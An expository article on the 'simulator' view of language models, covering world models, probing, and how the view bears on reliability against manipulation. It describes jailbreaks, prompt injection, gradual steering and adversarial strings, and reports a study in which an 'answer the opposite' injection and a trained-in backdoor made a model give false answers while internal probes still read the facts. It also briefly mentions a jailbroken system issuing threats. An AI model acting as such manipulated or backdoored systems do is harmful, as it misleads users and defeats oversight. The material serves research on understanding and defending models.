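# Language Models as World Simulators and Their Reliability Against Manipulation

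## What language models do and what "simulating a world" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program that repeatedly draws from those probabilities can write a letter or a novel. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Researchers disagree about what a network has to learn in order to predict text well. One account, which the pseudonymous writer janus put into its best-known form in 2022, is that it learns to simulate what the text describes, including objects, fictional worlds and the people who speak in them. On this account, the trained model is a *simulator*, a general rule for continuing any described situation. Anything it produces when run, such as a character, a place or a conversation, is a *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*).

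On this account, a prompt is evidence about which world and which speaker the model should continue, and the model changes its predictions to fit. Statisticians call this *conditioning*, as in Bayesian updating. The account matters for security because a hostile prompt is then false evidence, planted to make the model continue the wrong world or speaker. How much the account explains depends on what "simulate" means, and people use the word for claims of very different strength.

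### From next-token prediction to a chat assistant

Models work on *tokens*, chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At each position in the training text, training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training language models, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens.

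To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities (*sampling*), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Because the choice is random, one prompt has many possible continuations, and a single output is only one sample from that distribution. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. The continuation might turn the question into a multiple-choice item, add similar questions about England, Belgium and Italy, or answer it, and each of these would be a plausible document.

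The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages or files the system has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so information carries over from one turn to the next only through this text. The network receives all of the text as one sequence. Special markers show where one speaker stops and another starts, but the markers are also tokens, and the network processes them with the same computations it applies to every other token.

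Between input and output lie the *internal activations*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position carries a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention mainly moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time and often retrieves stored facts. If a model has an internal picture of the situation in a story, that picture must be in the vectors at these positions.

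A network with no training beyond next-token prediction is a *base model*. *Post-training* is the later training that turns it into an assistant. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then lists the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same base model, replies that Bush was president and gives the dates of his two terms. Both models produce the fact, but only the post-trained one responds as if it had been asked a question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said that the base model GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The difference is smaller than it used to be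 because developers now mix more varied material into the later part of base training.

Post-training usually begins with example conversations for the model to imitate. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer wins. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores, typically by maximising

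E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model π has moved from the model π_ref that training started from. The number β sets the price of moving. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

The penalty gives some reason to expect that much of the base model survives post-training, though how much is an open question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in the original training. Developers have since put far more compute and data into it, so that figure is a poor guide to current models.

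A deployed chat model writes one side of a dialogue. The developer formats the input as an exchange between a user and an "Assistant", and samples the Assistant's turn. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that this works in a rudimentary way even with a base model, because a helpful reply becomes the most likely continuation when the context starts with a few helpful conversations. They distinguish the model from the *Assistant*, the character whose turns it writes. The Assistant is a *persona*, a character with stable traits, and the same model can write many others.

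### Three readings of "the model simulates a world"

In a two-sentence story, Mara puts a key in a drawer, and then Ben moves it to a shelf. A model might continue the story correctly by having Mara find the key on the shelf.

On the *weak reading*, "the model simulates the story's world" means only that its outputs match what such a world would produce. Mara finds the key on the shelf, and nobody takes it out of the empty drawer. On the *middle reading*, the model also has an internal representation of the situation, a *world model*, and that representation causes the output. The model's activations contain a record that the key is on the shelf, and changing the record would change the text. On the *strong reading*, the model holds a state of the world and updates it step by step by a transition rule. After the first sentence, the record had the key in the drawer. At the second sentence,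 the model updated the record using a rule for moving things that works equally well for coins and cupboards.

Behaviour alone is enough to test the weak reading. A demanding version of it is *soundness*, which means never producing a continuation that the rules of the modelled world forbid. A sound model could still get the frequencies wrong, for instance by having characters lose their keys far too often. A finite set of tests cannot establish soundness unless it covers every case.

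Good performance alone doesn't show that the middle reading applies. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. Calling that table a model of the game seems unhelpful. The paper's definition therefore concerns the network's internals and has the following parts.

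There is a world W, and a process α that turns states of the world into input, here the text of the story. The network f maps input to output. Cut it at some intermediate layer, so that f₁ takes the input to the activations Z and f₂ takes the activations to the output. A world model M is a simplified version of the world, say a list of objects and their places. The activations contain M if some simple function g recovers it from them:

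g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for each world state w

where φ(w) is the correct simplified description of w. Both g and φ have to be simple. Without that limit, a sufficiently elaborate g could do all the work itself, and finding it would tell us little about the network.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks because simple word co-occurrence statistics already contain rough versions of many facts about the world. The world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute M from the output, since a network that has to output an object's location will represent that location. In the key story, an experimenter should therefore look for the key's location while the model is predicting something else.

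The world model is *causal* if it affects the output. It is completely causal if M alone determines the output, which Li and colleagues consider unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. It is partially causal if M determines some aspect of the output, such as which piece of furniture Mara walks to. They give the example of a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network generated negative reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it generated positive ones. A world model may also be *local*, operating only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They also allow the equations to hold approximately, so a network can meet the definition and still rely on crude shortcuts for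 part of its behaviour.

The strong reading goes beyond this definition, which covers the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A natural extension is to write sₜ for the state that g recovers after sentence t, and eₜ₊₁ for the event in the next sentence. The strong reading then requires a rule T such that

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, eₜ₊₁)

with the network itself computing the new state from the old one. To show this, an experimenter would have to edit the recorded state partway through a story and find that the later states follow from the edited one. Some networks would fail that test and still satisfy the middle reading. A network might ignore the key until the text needs its location, then search back for the last sentence that mentions it and copy the place. At that moment it has a causal representation of where the key is, but it never kept a running state.

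Every language model holds and updates a state if the "state" is the text so far and the "update" is appending a token. That description is true and sometimes useful, but it does not show whether anything tracks the key, so it should not count as satisfying the strong reading. The case is less trivial when the text describes the state of the world. *Language-only world models*, a category in the survey *World Models* (2026), predict the next state of an environment as a written description. One such system, WebDreamer, describes the likely results of several possible clicks on a web page before choosing one. Because the state is readable in the context window, the descriptions can provide evidence of a transition rule without anyone examining the activations.

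The strong reading also comes in degrees. *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture by Andreas (2024), compared several models of the solar system. A map answers questions about sizes and distances. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also predicts the next eclipse, but a user would have to take it apart to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A full physical simulation can answer that too, but needs much more computation. Some researchers reserve the term "world model" for the more capable models in this range. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) argues that a useful world model must capture the properties and interactions that determine how a system changes, as well as generate plausible data. Much of the argument over whether language models "have world models" is between people with different standards for what counts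 as one.

### Probes, and the gap between reading and use

The function g in the definition above is usually a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. The experimenter freezes the language model, runs it on many texts, and records the activations along with the correct value of the property, such as the key's location. The experimenter then trains the probe on part of this data and tests it on the rest. The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score.

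A high score shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but even this conclusion needs a control, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a standard control, in which the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. If the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy may come from the probe's own training rather than from information in the activations.

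But even a probe with excellent controls doesn't show whether the model uses the property. The experimenter trains the probe after the model is finished, without using the model's own later layers. If the key's location were encoded in one half of the activations and the later layers took input only from the other half, the probe would score perfectly even though the location had no effect on the text.

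The gap appears in real networks, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in a language model, and found that the probe's weights alone did not identify which internal features the model's behaviour depended on.

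Evidence of use comes from intervention. One method removes the property. If w is the direction in activation space that a linear probe has learned, the experimenter replaces the activation vector h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the component of h along w, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Another method, *activation patching*, copies the relevant activations from a run on one text into a run on another. If activations from a story with the key on the shelf make the model write "shelf" in a story where the key is in the drawer, then the model uses what they carry. Barez and colleagues list the pitfalls. Removal can damage neighbouring information, so a change in behaviour may have another cause. And if nothing changes, the model may simply hold a second copy elsewhere.

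### Kinds of manipulation, and what "reliable" means for each

Everything so far concerns inputs that nobody chose to make the model fail. An attacker picks inputs because they make it fail, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. Because outputs are sampled, a prompt that fails once may also succeed when repeated. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%. Anyone who claims that a model is reliable therefore needs to state what the attacker may do and how many times.

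A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might present the request as part of a story or ask the model to play a character without the usual scruples. A model is reliable against jailbreaks if its refusals depend on what the user is really asking for, however the user frames it. It must also answer harmless requests that use the same framing, such as a novelist's request for a villain's menacing speech, because otherwise a model that refused everything would count as reliable.

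In *prompt injection*, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. A reliable model should still use the material to inform what it tells the user, as the user wants, but must not let it change whose instructions it follows.

*Gradual steering in conversation* spreads the attack over many turns, and each message may look innocent. The user might get the model to agree to a small step, then a slightly larger one, or slowly draw the Assistant into a different character. Context can legitimately change the right answer, so replies may differ between early and late turns. But a late request should face the same limits it would have faced if the user had made it plainly at the start, with the same relevant facts. The Assistant's traits should also stay recognisably its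 own throughout the conversation.

A *non-semantic attack* is an input that changes a model's behaviour even though it means nothing to a human reader. Such inputs are usually found by automated search, which tries many strings of tokens and keeps those that make the attacker's preferred output more probable. A model is reliable against these strings if adding one to its input leaves the distribution of its outputs roughly unchanged.

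These kinds of attack overlap because they are defined by different features. Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who plants the text, gradual steering is defined by its timing, and non-semantic attacks are defined by their form. An attacker could combine a prompt injection with a non-semantic attack by hiding a meaningless string in a web page. Non-semantic attacks are the hardest to fit into the simulator account. A false story about who is speaking is easy to describe as misleading evidence about a world, but it is much less clear what a string of gibberish would be evidence about.

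## The argument that predicting text requires simulating what it describes

janus published the essay "Simulators" in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known language models of the time were base models such as GPT-3, and the essay asked what sort of thing training on prediction alone produces. Writers on AI safety already had a list of candidates, which they had drawn up before any such system existed. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' Simulators*, describes three of them. An agent has a built-in goal and pursues it without further instruction, a genie carries out orders, and an oracle answers questions. janus also considered the tool, which does one particular job, as route-planning software does.

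### Why janus rejected the older categories

A base model makes a poor agent because it has no goal that stays the same when the prompt changes. It will continue a pacifist's speech or a general's. Even predicting text doesn't seem to be its goal, because a system with that goal should try to make its text easier to predict, for example by steering every story into repetition. As janus pointed out, base training never rewards this. During base training, the network is only scored on its predictions of text that already exists, so it cannot influence what comes next.

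A base model is also not an oracle, because training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. If people usually answer a question wrongly, a good predictor gives the wrong answer a high probability. A base model is a bad genie too, because the text that follows an order in a document doesn't always fulfill it. When Alexander ordered an early GPT model to write a poem about trees, it did so badly. Nor is a base model a tool, because nobody trained it for any particular job.

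A base model can still imitate all four. Alexander retells a case from the essay in which a user got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was the same both times, but the second prompt described a smarter speaker.

janus therefore compared the trained model to a law of physics. The same physical laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, and nobody concludes from the failed paper that physics hasn't learned the material. Knowledge and goals belong to the students. In the same way, janus argued, beliefs and aims belong to the simulacra and not to the simulator. It follows that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, give the example of a hero in a story. The model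 writes the hero's plans, and it also writes the enemies who ruin them, because stories usually have enemies.

### From prediction to simulation

The argument has these steps:

1. Training penalises a network by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Only a network whose probabilities match the true frequencies reaches the lowest possible average penalty.
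2. What comes next in a text depends on things behind the text, such as where objects are in a scene and what the author believes.
3. A network that keeps improving at prediction must therefore come to capture those things.
4. Repeated sampling turns the predictions into a process that unfolds over time, such as a conversation or a chess game.
5. The network is thus a rule for continuing whatever situation the prompt describes.

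The weakest step in the argument is the move from better prediction to capturing what lies behind the text. A perfect predictor would have to capture everything that affects the text, but no real network is close to perfect, and an imperfect one can improve for a long time in other ways. Even a perfect predictor would not always work by simulation. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page listing products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The list's author could easily pick the primes first and multiply them. A predictor reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is hard for large numbers. It needs an ability the author may have lacked, and it finds the answer by a different process.

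This example counts against the strongest version of the account, which Bereska and Gavves call the "simulator hypothesis". It holds that, with strong enough optimisation, a text predictor will simulate the causal processes that created the text. The claims worth testing are weaker than this but stronger than the trivial version, in which the state is just the text so far.

The training objective alone cannot settle whether a language model simulates what its text describes. Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues against dismissing language models as mere next-token predictors. Alexander points out that, at one level of description, people also predict their next sensation, and argues that this tells us little about how they think. The same argument applies to anyone who infers from the objective that a model is a simulator without looking at the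 trained network.

### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made a narrower claim that experiments can check, applying the middle reading of "simulates" to authors. A writer's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be give rise to an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words. Training text contains only the words, but Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations causally affect what the model writes.

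To show how it could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, which were not labeled by author. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the other 36% only with type O. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

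The network's articles contradict one another about this toy world, though each article usually keeps to one author's view. The demonstration is clean, but Andreas built the data so that author type was the only hidden cause worth inferring. Real text has far more hidden causes, and they are harder to separate.

Andreas's evidence from real models comes partly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions, so the model must have been able to give some true answers that it gave only when the prompt described the speaker. However, the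 evidence is purely behavioural, and 42% of answers were still wrong under the best prompt. Andreas describes the representations found so far as narrow slices that serve particular tasks.

### Role-play with nobody behind the mask

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied janus's distinction to chat systems. They suggest describing such a system as playing a character, so that people can talk about the character's beliefs and wishes without attributing any to the network. They prefer to compare the system to an improviser, because an actor in a scripted play knows the part in advance. At each point in a conversation, many characters remain consistent with what the system has written so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

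Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chat system to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but they argue that the system doesn't settle on an object and only keeps its answers consistent with one another. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. This happens when nothing in the context records a choice, so the system could avoid it by writing the object down in hidden notes.

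Shanahan and colleagues' most contested claim is that the model has no personality of its own behind the characters it plays. They write that it has no "true authentic voice" and that it is "role-play all the way down". On their account, a jailbreak that gets a chat system to issue threats produces another character rather than revealing the model's real personality, because the training text contains plenty of threatening characters. They still consider role-play dangerous, since a victim loses real money if a system with access to a bank account plays a swindler.

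The argument that there is no agent behind the characters a model simulates depends heavily on how base models are trained. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after further training.

### The prompt as evidence

All these versions share a piece of probability theory. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation, and s a situation that could have produced the prompt, such as a kind of document with a certain author. Then

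P(y | x) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) · P(s | x)

The probability of the next text is a sum over possible situations. Each term is the text's probability in that situation, multiplied by the situation's probability given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the second factor:

P(s | x) = P(x | s) · P(s) / Σₛ′ P(x | s′) · P(s′)

Here P(s) is how common the situation is in the training text, and P(x | s) is how likely the prompt is in that situation.

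In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Greenblatt (2023) gave an OpenAI model the opening of an article with a New York dateline, in which Senator John McCain has just turned up tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he estimated that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

Some invented numbers show how that could come about. Suppose there are only two situations, satire and real news, and 1% of articles are satire. Suppose also that this opening is 1,000 times as likely in satire as in news. The weights are then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for satire and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for news, so

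P(satire | x) = 10 / 10.99 ≈ 0.91

Let y be a next sentence in which McCain calmly discusses his tips. If y has a probability of 30% in satire and 1% in news, then

P(y | x) ≈ 0.30 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.27

Now somebody adds a news agency's byline, which is 50 times as likely to appear on real news as on satire, whatever the opening. The odds of satire fall from about 10 to 1 to about 1 to 5, a 17% probability, and the probability of y drops to 0.30 × 0.17 + 0.01 × 0.83 ≈ 0.06. The model has updated correctly on false evidence, which is the kind of evidence a hostile prompt supplies.

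The formula holds for any probability distribution and any way of dividing up the possibilities, so it is not an empirical finding. The empirical claim is that a network's outputs behave as if it had computed the sum over situations that people would recognise. Greenblatt objects that the word "simulation" suggests one definite world, while the formula describes uncertainty over many. Some readers of his essay replied that they had always understood the word to include that uncertainty.

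Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when a predictor can identify the right situation from a strange prompt. Their example lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". No ordinary biography jumps from person to person like this, yet GPT-3 rated "Polish" the most likely next word. In their analysis, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong situation, relative to the right one, by

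exp(n · r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the wrong situation's weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

The proof assumes that the network has matched its training distribution exactly, that the right situation is among those behind the training text, and that each example carries enough information to outweigh the prompt's unusual format. These assumptions may not hold when an attacker writes the prompt. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents and found that learning from examples depended on the documents having hidden situations of this kind.

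### Objections and replies

Low prediction loss on the training data doesn't determine how a model behaves on other text. Greenblatt shows this by adding to an ordinary model one token that never occurs in the training text. The modified model gives this token a probability of 1% at every position, and can behave in any way once the token has appeared. Its average loss is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 per token higher than the original model's. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the special token with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996, so nearly every long text goes wrong.

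A defender can reply that ordinary training has no tendency to produce such a model. But in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes raises a problem that doesn't depend on a contrived example. Suppose a prompt asks for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run. The right continuation might be what the instruments would have shown, or what somebody writing such a document would have made up. The training text doesn't determine which. Such ambiguities may rarely matter in ordinary use, but attackers can look for them.

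Another objection is that a language model may contain many local models that don't form a coherent model of the world. In *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, Manheim argues that language models switch between fragments of knowledge as an improviser switches between roles, without reliable boundaries between the fragments. He points to a chatbot that answered a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books. A reader objected that the chatbot had said it was discussing the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist would have happily answered too.

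Andreas's encyclopedia example is a better reply. A good model of many disagreeing authors should produce documents that contradict each other, so only contradictions within a document count against the account. Andreas quotes one from a GPT-3 model, which continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that she always made it for the narrator as a child. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from a success, because a language model that handles one story well may have a sound model of that story and nothing that carries over to the next.

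Post-training raises a more serious difficulty. It scores the model's own answers, so janus's argument that training never rewards a model for the effects of its outputs no longer applies. Bereska and Gavves therefore treat reinforcement learning as a way to turn a simulator into an agent. Alexander replied in 2023 that the model still only simulates, and that post-training fixes which character it plays. The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah develops a similar idea.

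The mathematics allows for both views. The model that maximises the post-training objective from the previous section, with score r and price β, is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the earlier model as the prior and the score as evidence. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of 1% and scores 1, while all others score 0. With β = 1, its probability rises to about 2.7%, and the result is still recognisably the old model with a slight preference for that answer. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%, and the old probabilities hardly matter. Real training also stops before it reaches this optimum, so we cannot use the formula to determine how much of the simulator remains.

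There is some direct evidence that models still condition on their context after post-training. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They measured the probability that the next yes-or-no answer would fit it too. The probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as expected if evidence for the persona accumulates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Bayesian formula predicted the probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas. The predictions were for held-out strengths of a second intervention, which altered the model's activations directly, so they don't show that the fitted formula would work for a new persona. The formula also had to give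 each further example less weight than the last, whereas exact updating on independent examples would weight them equally, so the results show only roughly Bayesian behaviour on a narrow task.

Finally, the idea that models are simulators may be able to explain any behaviour after the fact. A correct answer can be attributed to simulating an expert, and a wrong one to simulating somebody ignorant. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes a model that reviewed films that don't exist when asked to write in the voices of characters known for their honesty. The simulator view predicted that honest characters would say they hadn't heard of the films. A defender can answer that people rarely review imaginary films, so the request was evidence that these films existed in the characters' world. That may well be right, but the defender would have had an equally good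 explanation if the characters had said they didn't know the films.

Barnes doubts that the simulator account adds much to the statement that a model predicts what would come next in its training data. One reply to her essay is that the account leads people to expect different behaviour when the context suggests a different speaker, which they might otherwise overlook. In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (2025), Petillo, Herrington and colleagues defend the simulator view as a useful metaphor. A metaphor can suggest good experiments, but it gives no reason to trust a model when someone is trying to manipulate it.

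### Four predictions that could fail

The account becomes testable when its supporters say in advance what it rules out. The first prediction, which restates the middle reading, is that *models track the objects a text describes*. Changing the model's internal record of where Mara's key is should therefore change the rest of the story. The prediction fails if models rely on surface cues, such as which piece of furniture the text mentioned last, and make mistakes whenever those cues are misleading.

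*Behaviour follows evidence about genre and speaker.* A change to the prompt should affect the output in roughly the way a well-read person would expect, in both direction and size. For example, a news agency's byline should change the output much more than an extra blank line. The TruthfulQA results support the prediction about direction, but large effects from trivial formatting changes would count against the prediction about size.

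*Goals belong to characters, not to the model.* If so, the goals should change when the character changes. A model that pursued the same goal through many unrelated characters would be evidence against this account, particularly if it had to write them out of character to do so. This evidence is most likely to be found in post-trained models, since their training rewards the results of what they write.

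*Meaningless strings should have little effect.* If a string is about equally unlikely in every situation, P(x | s) is nearly the same for every s, so the string barely changes the probabilities of the situations. One of Manheim's readers typed the pound sign 2,000 times and asked a GPT model how many there were, and it answered that there are ten in the word "Thanksgiving". Manheim agreed that the simulator account doesn't explain everything. Still, a confused answer to a bizarre input is a fairly mild failure, and it would be much worse for the account if an attacker could find gibberish that reliably produced a chosen behaviour. A defender of the account could always say afterwards that the gibberish must have been strong evidence for something, so a fair test requires somebody to judge what a string is evidence for before seeing what it does.

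## How models keep track of objects, and whether that record survives manipulation

The simulator account predicts that models keep an internal record of where the objects in a text are, and researchers have found one, at least for simple texts. The record survives an instruction to give wrong answers, though that test is easier than it sounds. It is less robust when objects move, because an ordinary sentence about one box can make a model lose track of an object in another.

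### Binding

If a model stored only the words in "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," it would have no record of who lives where. It also has to link each person to the right country, and researchers call this link *binding*.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build on an earlier discovery about how models do this. The activation at each name or country is roughly the sum of two vectors. One depends on the word, and the other on which pair the word belongs to:

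Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₀  Z(Laos) = g(Laos) + c₀

Z(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₁  Z(Peru) = g(Peru) + c₁

Here f and g give the word parts, and b and c are the binding parts. The network treats the vectors b₀ and c₀ as a match, even though they may differ.

Researchers can test this by adding b₁ − b₀ to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's. The model then answers "Peru" when asked where Alice lives, although the text and the word parts are unchanged. Swapping the binding parts of the two countries has the same effect. They estimate b₁ − b₀ by subtracting the first person's activation from the second's in 200 texts with different names and averaging the results, which roughly cancels out the word parts.

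The model seems to use binding as a lookup key. Given a question about Bob, the 40-layer network that Feng and colleagues studied retrieves his binding part at around layer 15, then uses it at around layer 30 to find the country whose binding part matches.

To read bindings from unfamiliar texts, they also needed to know which directions in activation space carry them. They took a text about two people and moved the binding parts to their midpoints, which left the model guessing between the two countries. Then they shifted the first person's activation by a small vector x and the matching country's by y, shifted the other pair by −x and −y, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country. If x and y match, they restore the link and F rises above 0.5. The second derivative

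H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ F(x, y)

therefore shows which pairs of directions the model treats as matching.

The 50 strongest of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the countries of any two people in texts about three people, even though H came from texts about two. Random subspaces of any size failed to swap the bindings without also swapping the words. For this narrow kind of fact, the middle reading of "simulates" holds because changing the record changes the answer.

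### Reading the record of a misled model

Feng and colleagues used these bindings to build *propositional probes*, which turn activations into statements such as "Alice lives in Laos". Their main model was Tulu-2-13b, a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 2. Each text gave a country, a favourite food and an occupation for each of two people. Four linear probes identified the names, countries, foods and occupations. A simple program then matched each country, food or occupation to the name with the most similar binding part.

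The researchers trained the probes only on texts made from a fixed template. The harder tests used short stories that another model wrote from the same kinds of facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, the researchers asked Tulu about each fact directly and allowed only answers of the right type, such as countries.

They then tested a simple form of prompt injection by putting an instruction to answer the opposite before each text. In a separate experiment, they planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, by training the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table shows two scores. Exact match is the share of texts with all six facts right and nothing added. Overlap is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the output and the answer key combined, averaged over texts.

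| Text | Exact match: answers | Exact match: probes | Overlap: answers | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Template, opposite instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Short story, opposite instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish story, opposite instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
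| Spanish story, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much worse but barely affected the probes. However, the fall from 1.00 to 0.07 overstates the attack's effect. An output with four of the six facts right has an overlap of 4 / (6 + 6 − 4) = 0.5, so the misled model was probably still right about most of the facts. The probes also did worse on ordinary short stories than on the templates, recovering all six facts only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for the model's own answers.

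The backdoor did more damage. The model never answered correctly, and the probes' exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09, although they still recovered most of the facts. The extra training either damaged the record or changed the activations so that the old probes had more trouble reading it.

Feng and colleagues also tested for gender bias, using texts that stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The probe was less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, for instance by describing a female chief executive. The model's answers showed the same bias much more strongly. They concluded that bias enters both when the model binds a gender to a job and when it answers, which means the record itself can be wrong without any attack.

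Word order can distort the record too. One set of texts said that Alice and Bob are friends, and that the latter lives in Germany and the former in France. The probes recovered both facts in 44% of these texts. Assigning each country to a random person would succeed 25% of the time, and matching people to countries by order of mention would never succeed, so the bindings seem to mix meaning with order. The model also had trouble with unusual orders, and tended to name both people "Alice" when a text said that Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France.

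### Why an instruction to invert is an easy test

A model usually has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite one. A model that follows the instruction should therefore still have an accurate record of where Alice lives, so finding one is not very surprising. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the instruction made the model bind Alice to Peru from the start and then answer accurately from that binding. But the instruction only interferes with the step from record to answer, and following it doesn't require the model to change the record.

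An attacker could try to corrupt the model's record by adding a false sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that Alice has moved to Peru. A working probe should then output Peru, because that is what the text says. Feng and colleagues measured whether the probes were faithful to the input, and by that standard Peru would be correct. Their result is therefore limited as evidence about manipulation in general, because when a hostile prompt works by supplying false evidence, a model that records the evidence faithfully has a false record.

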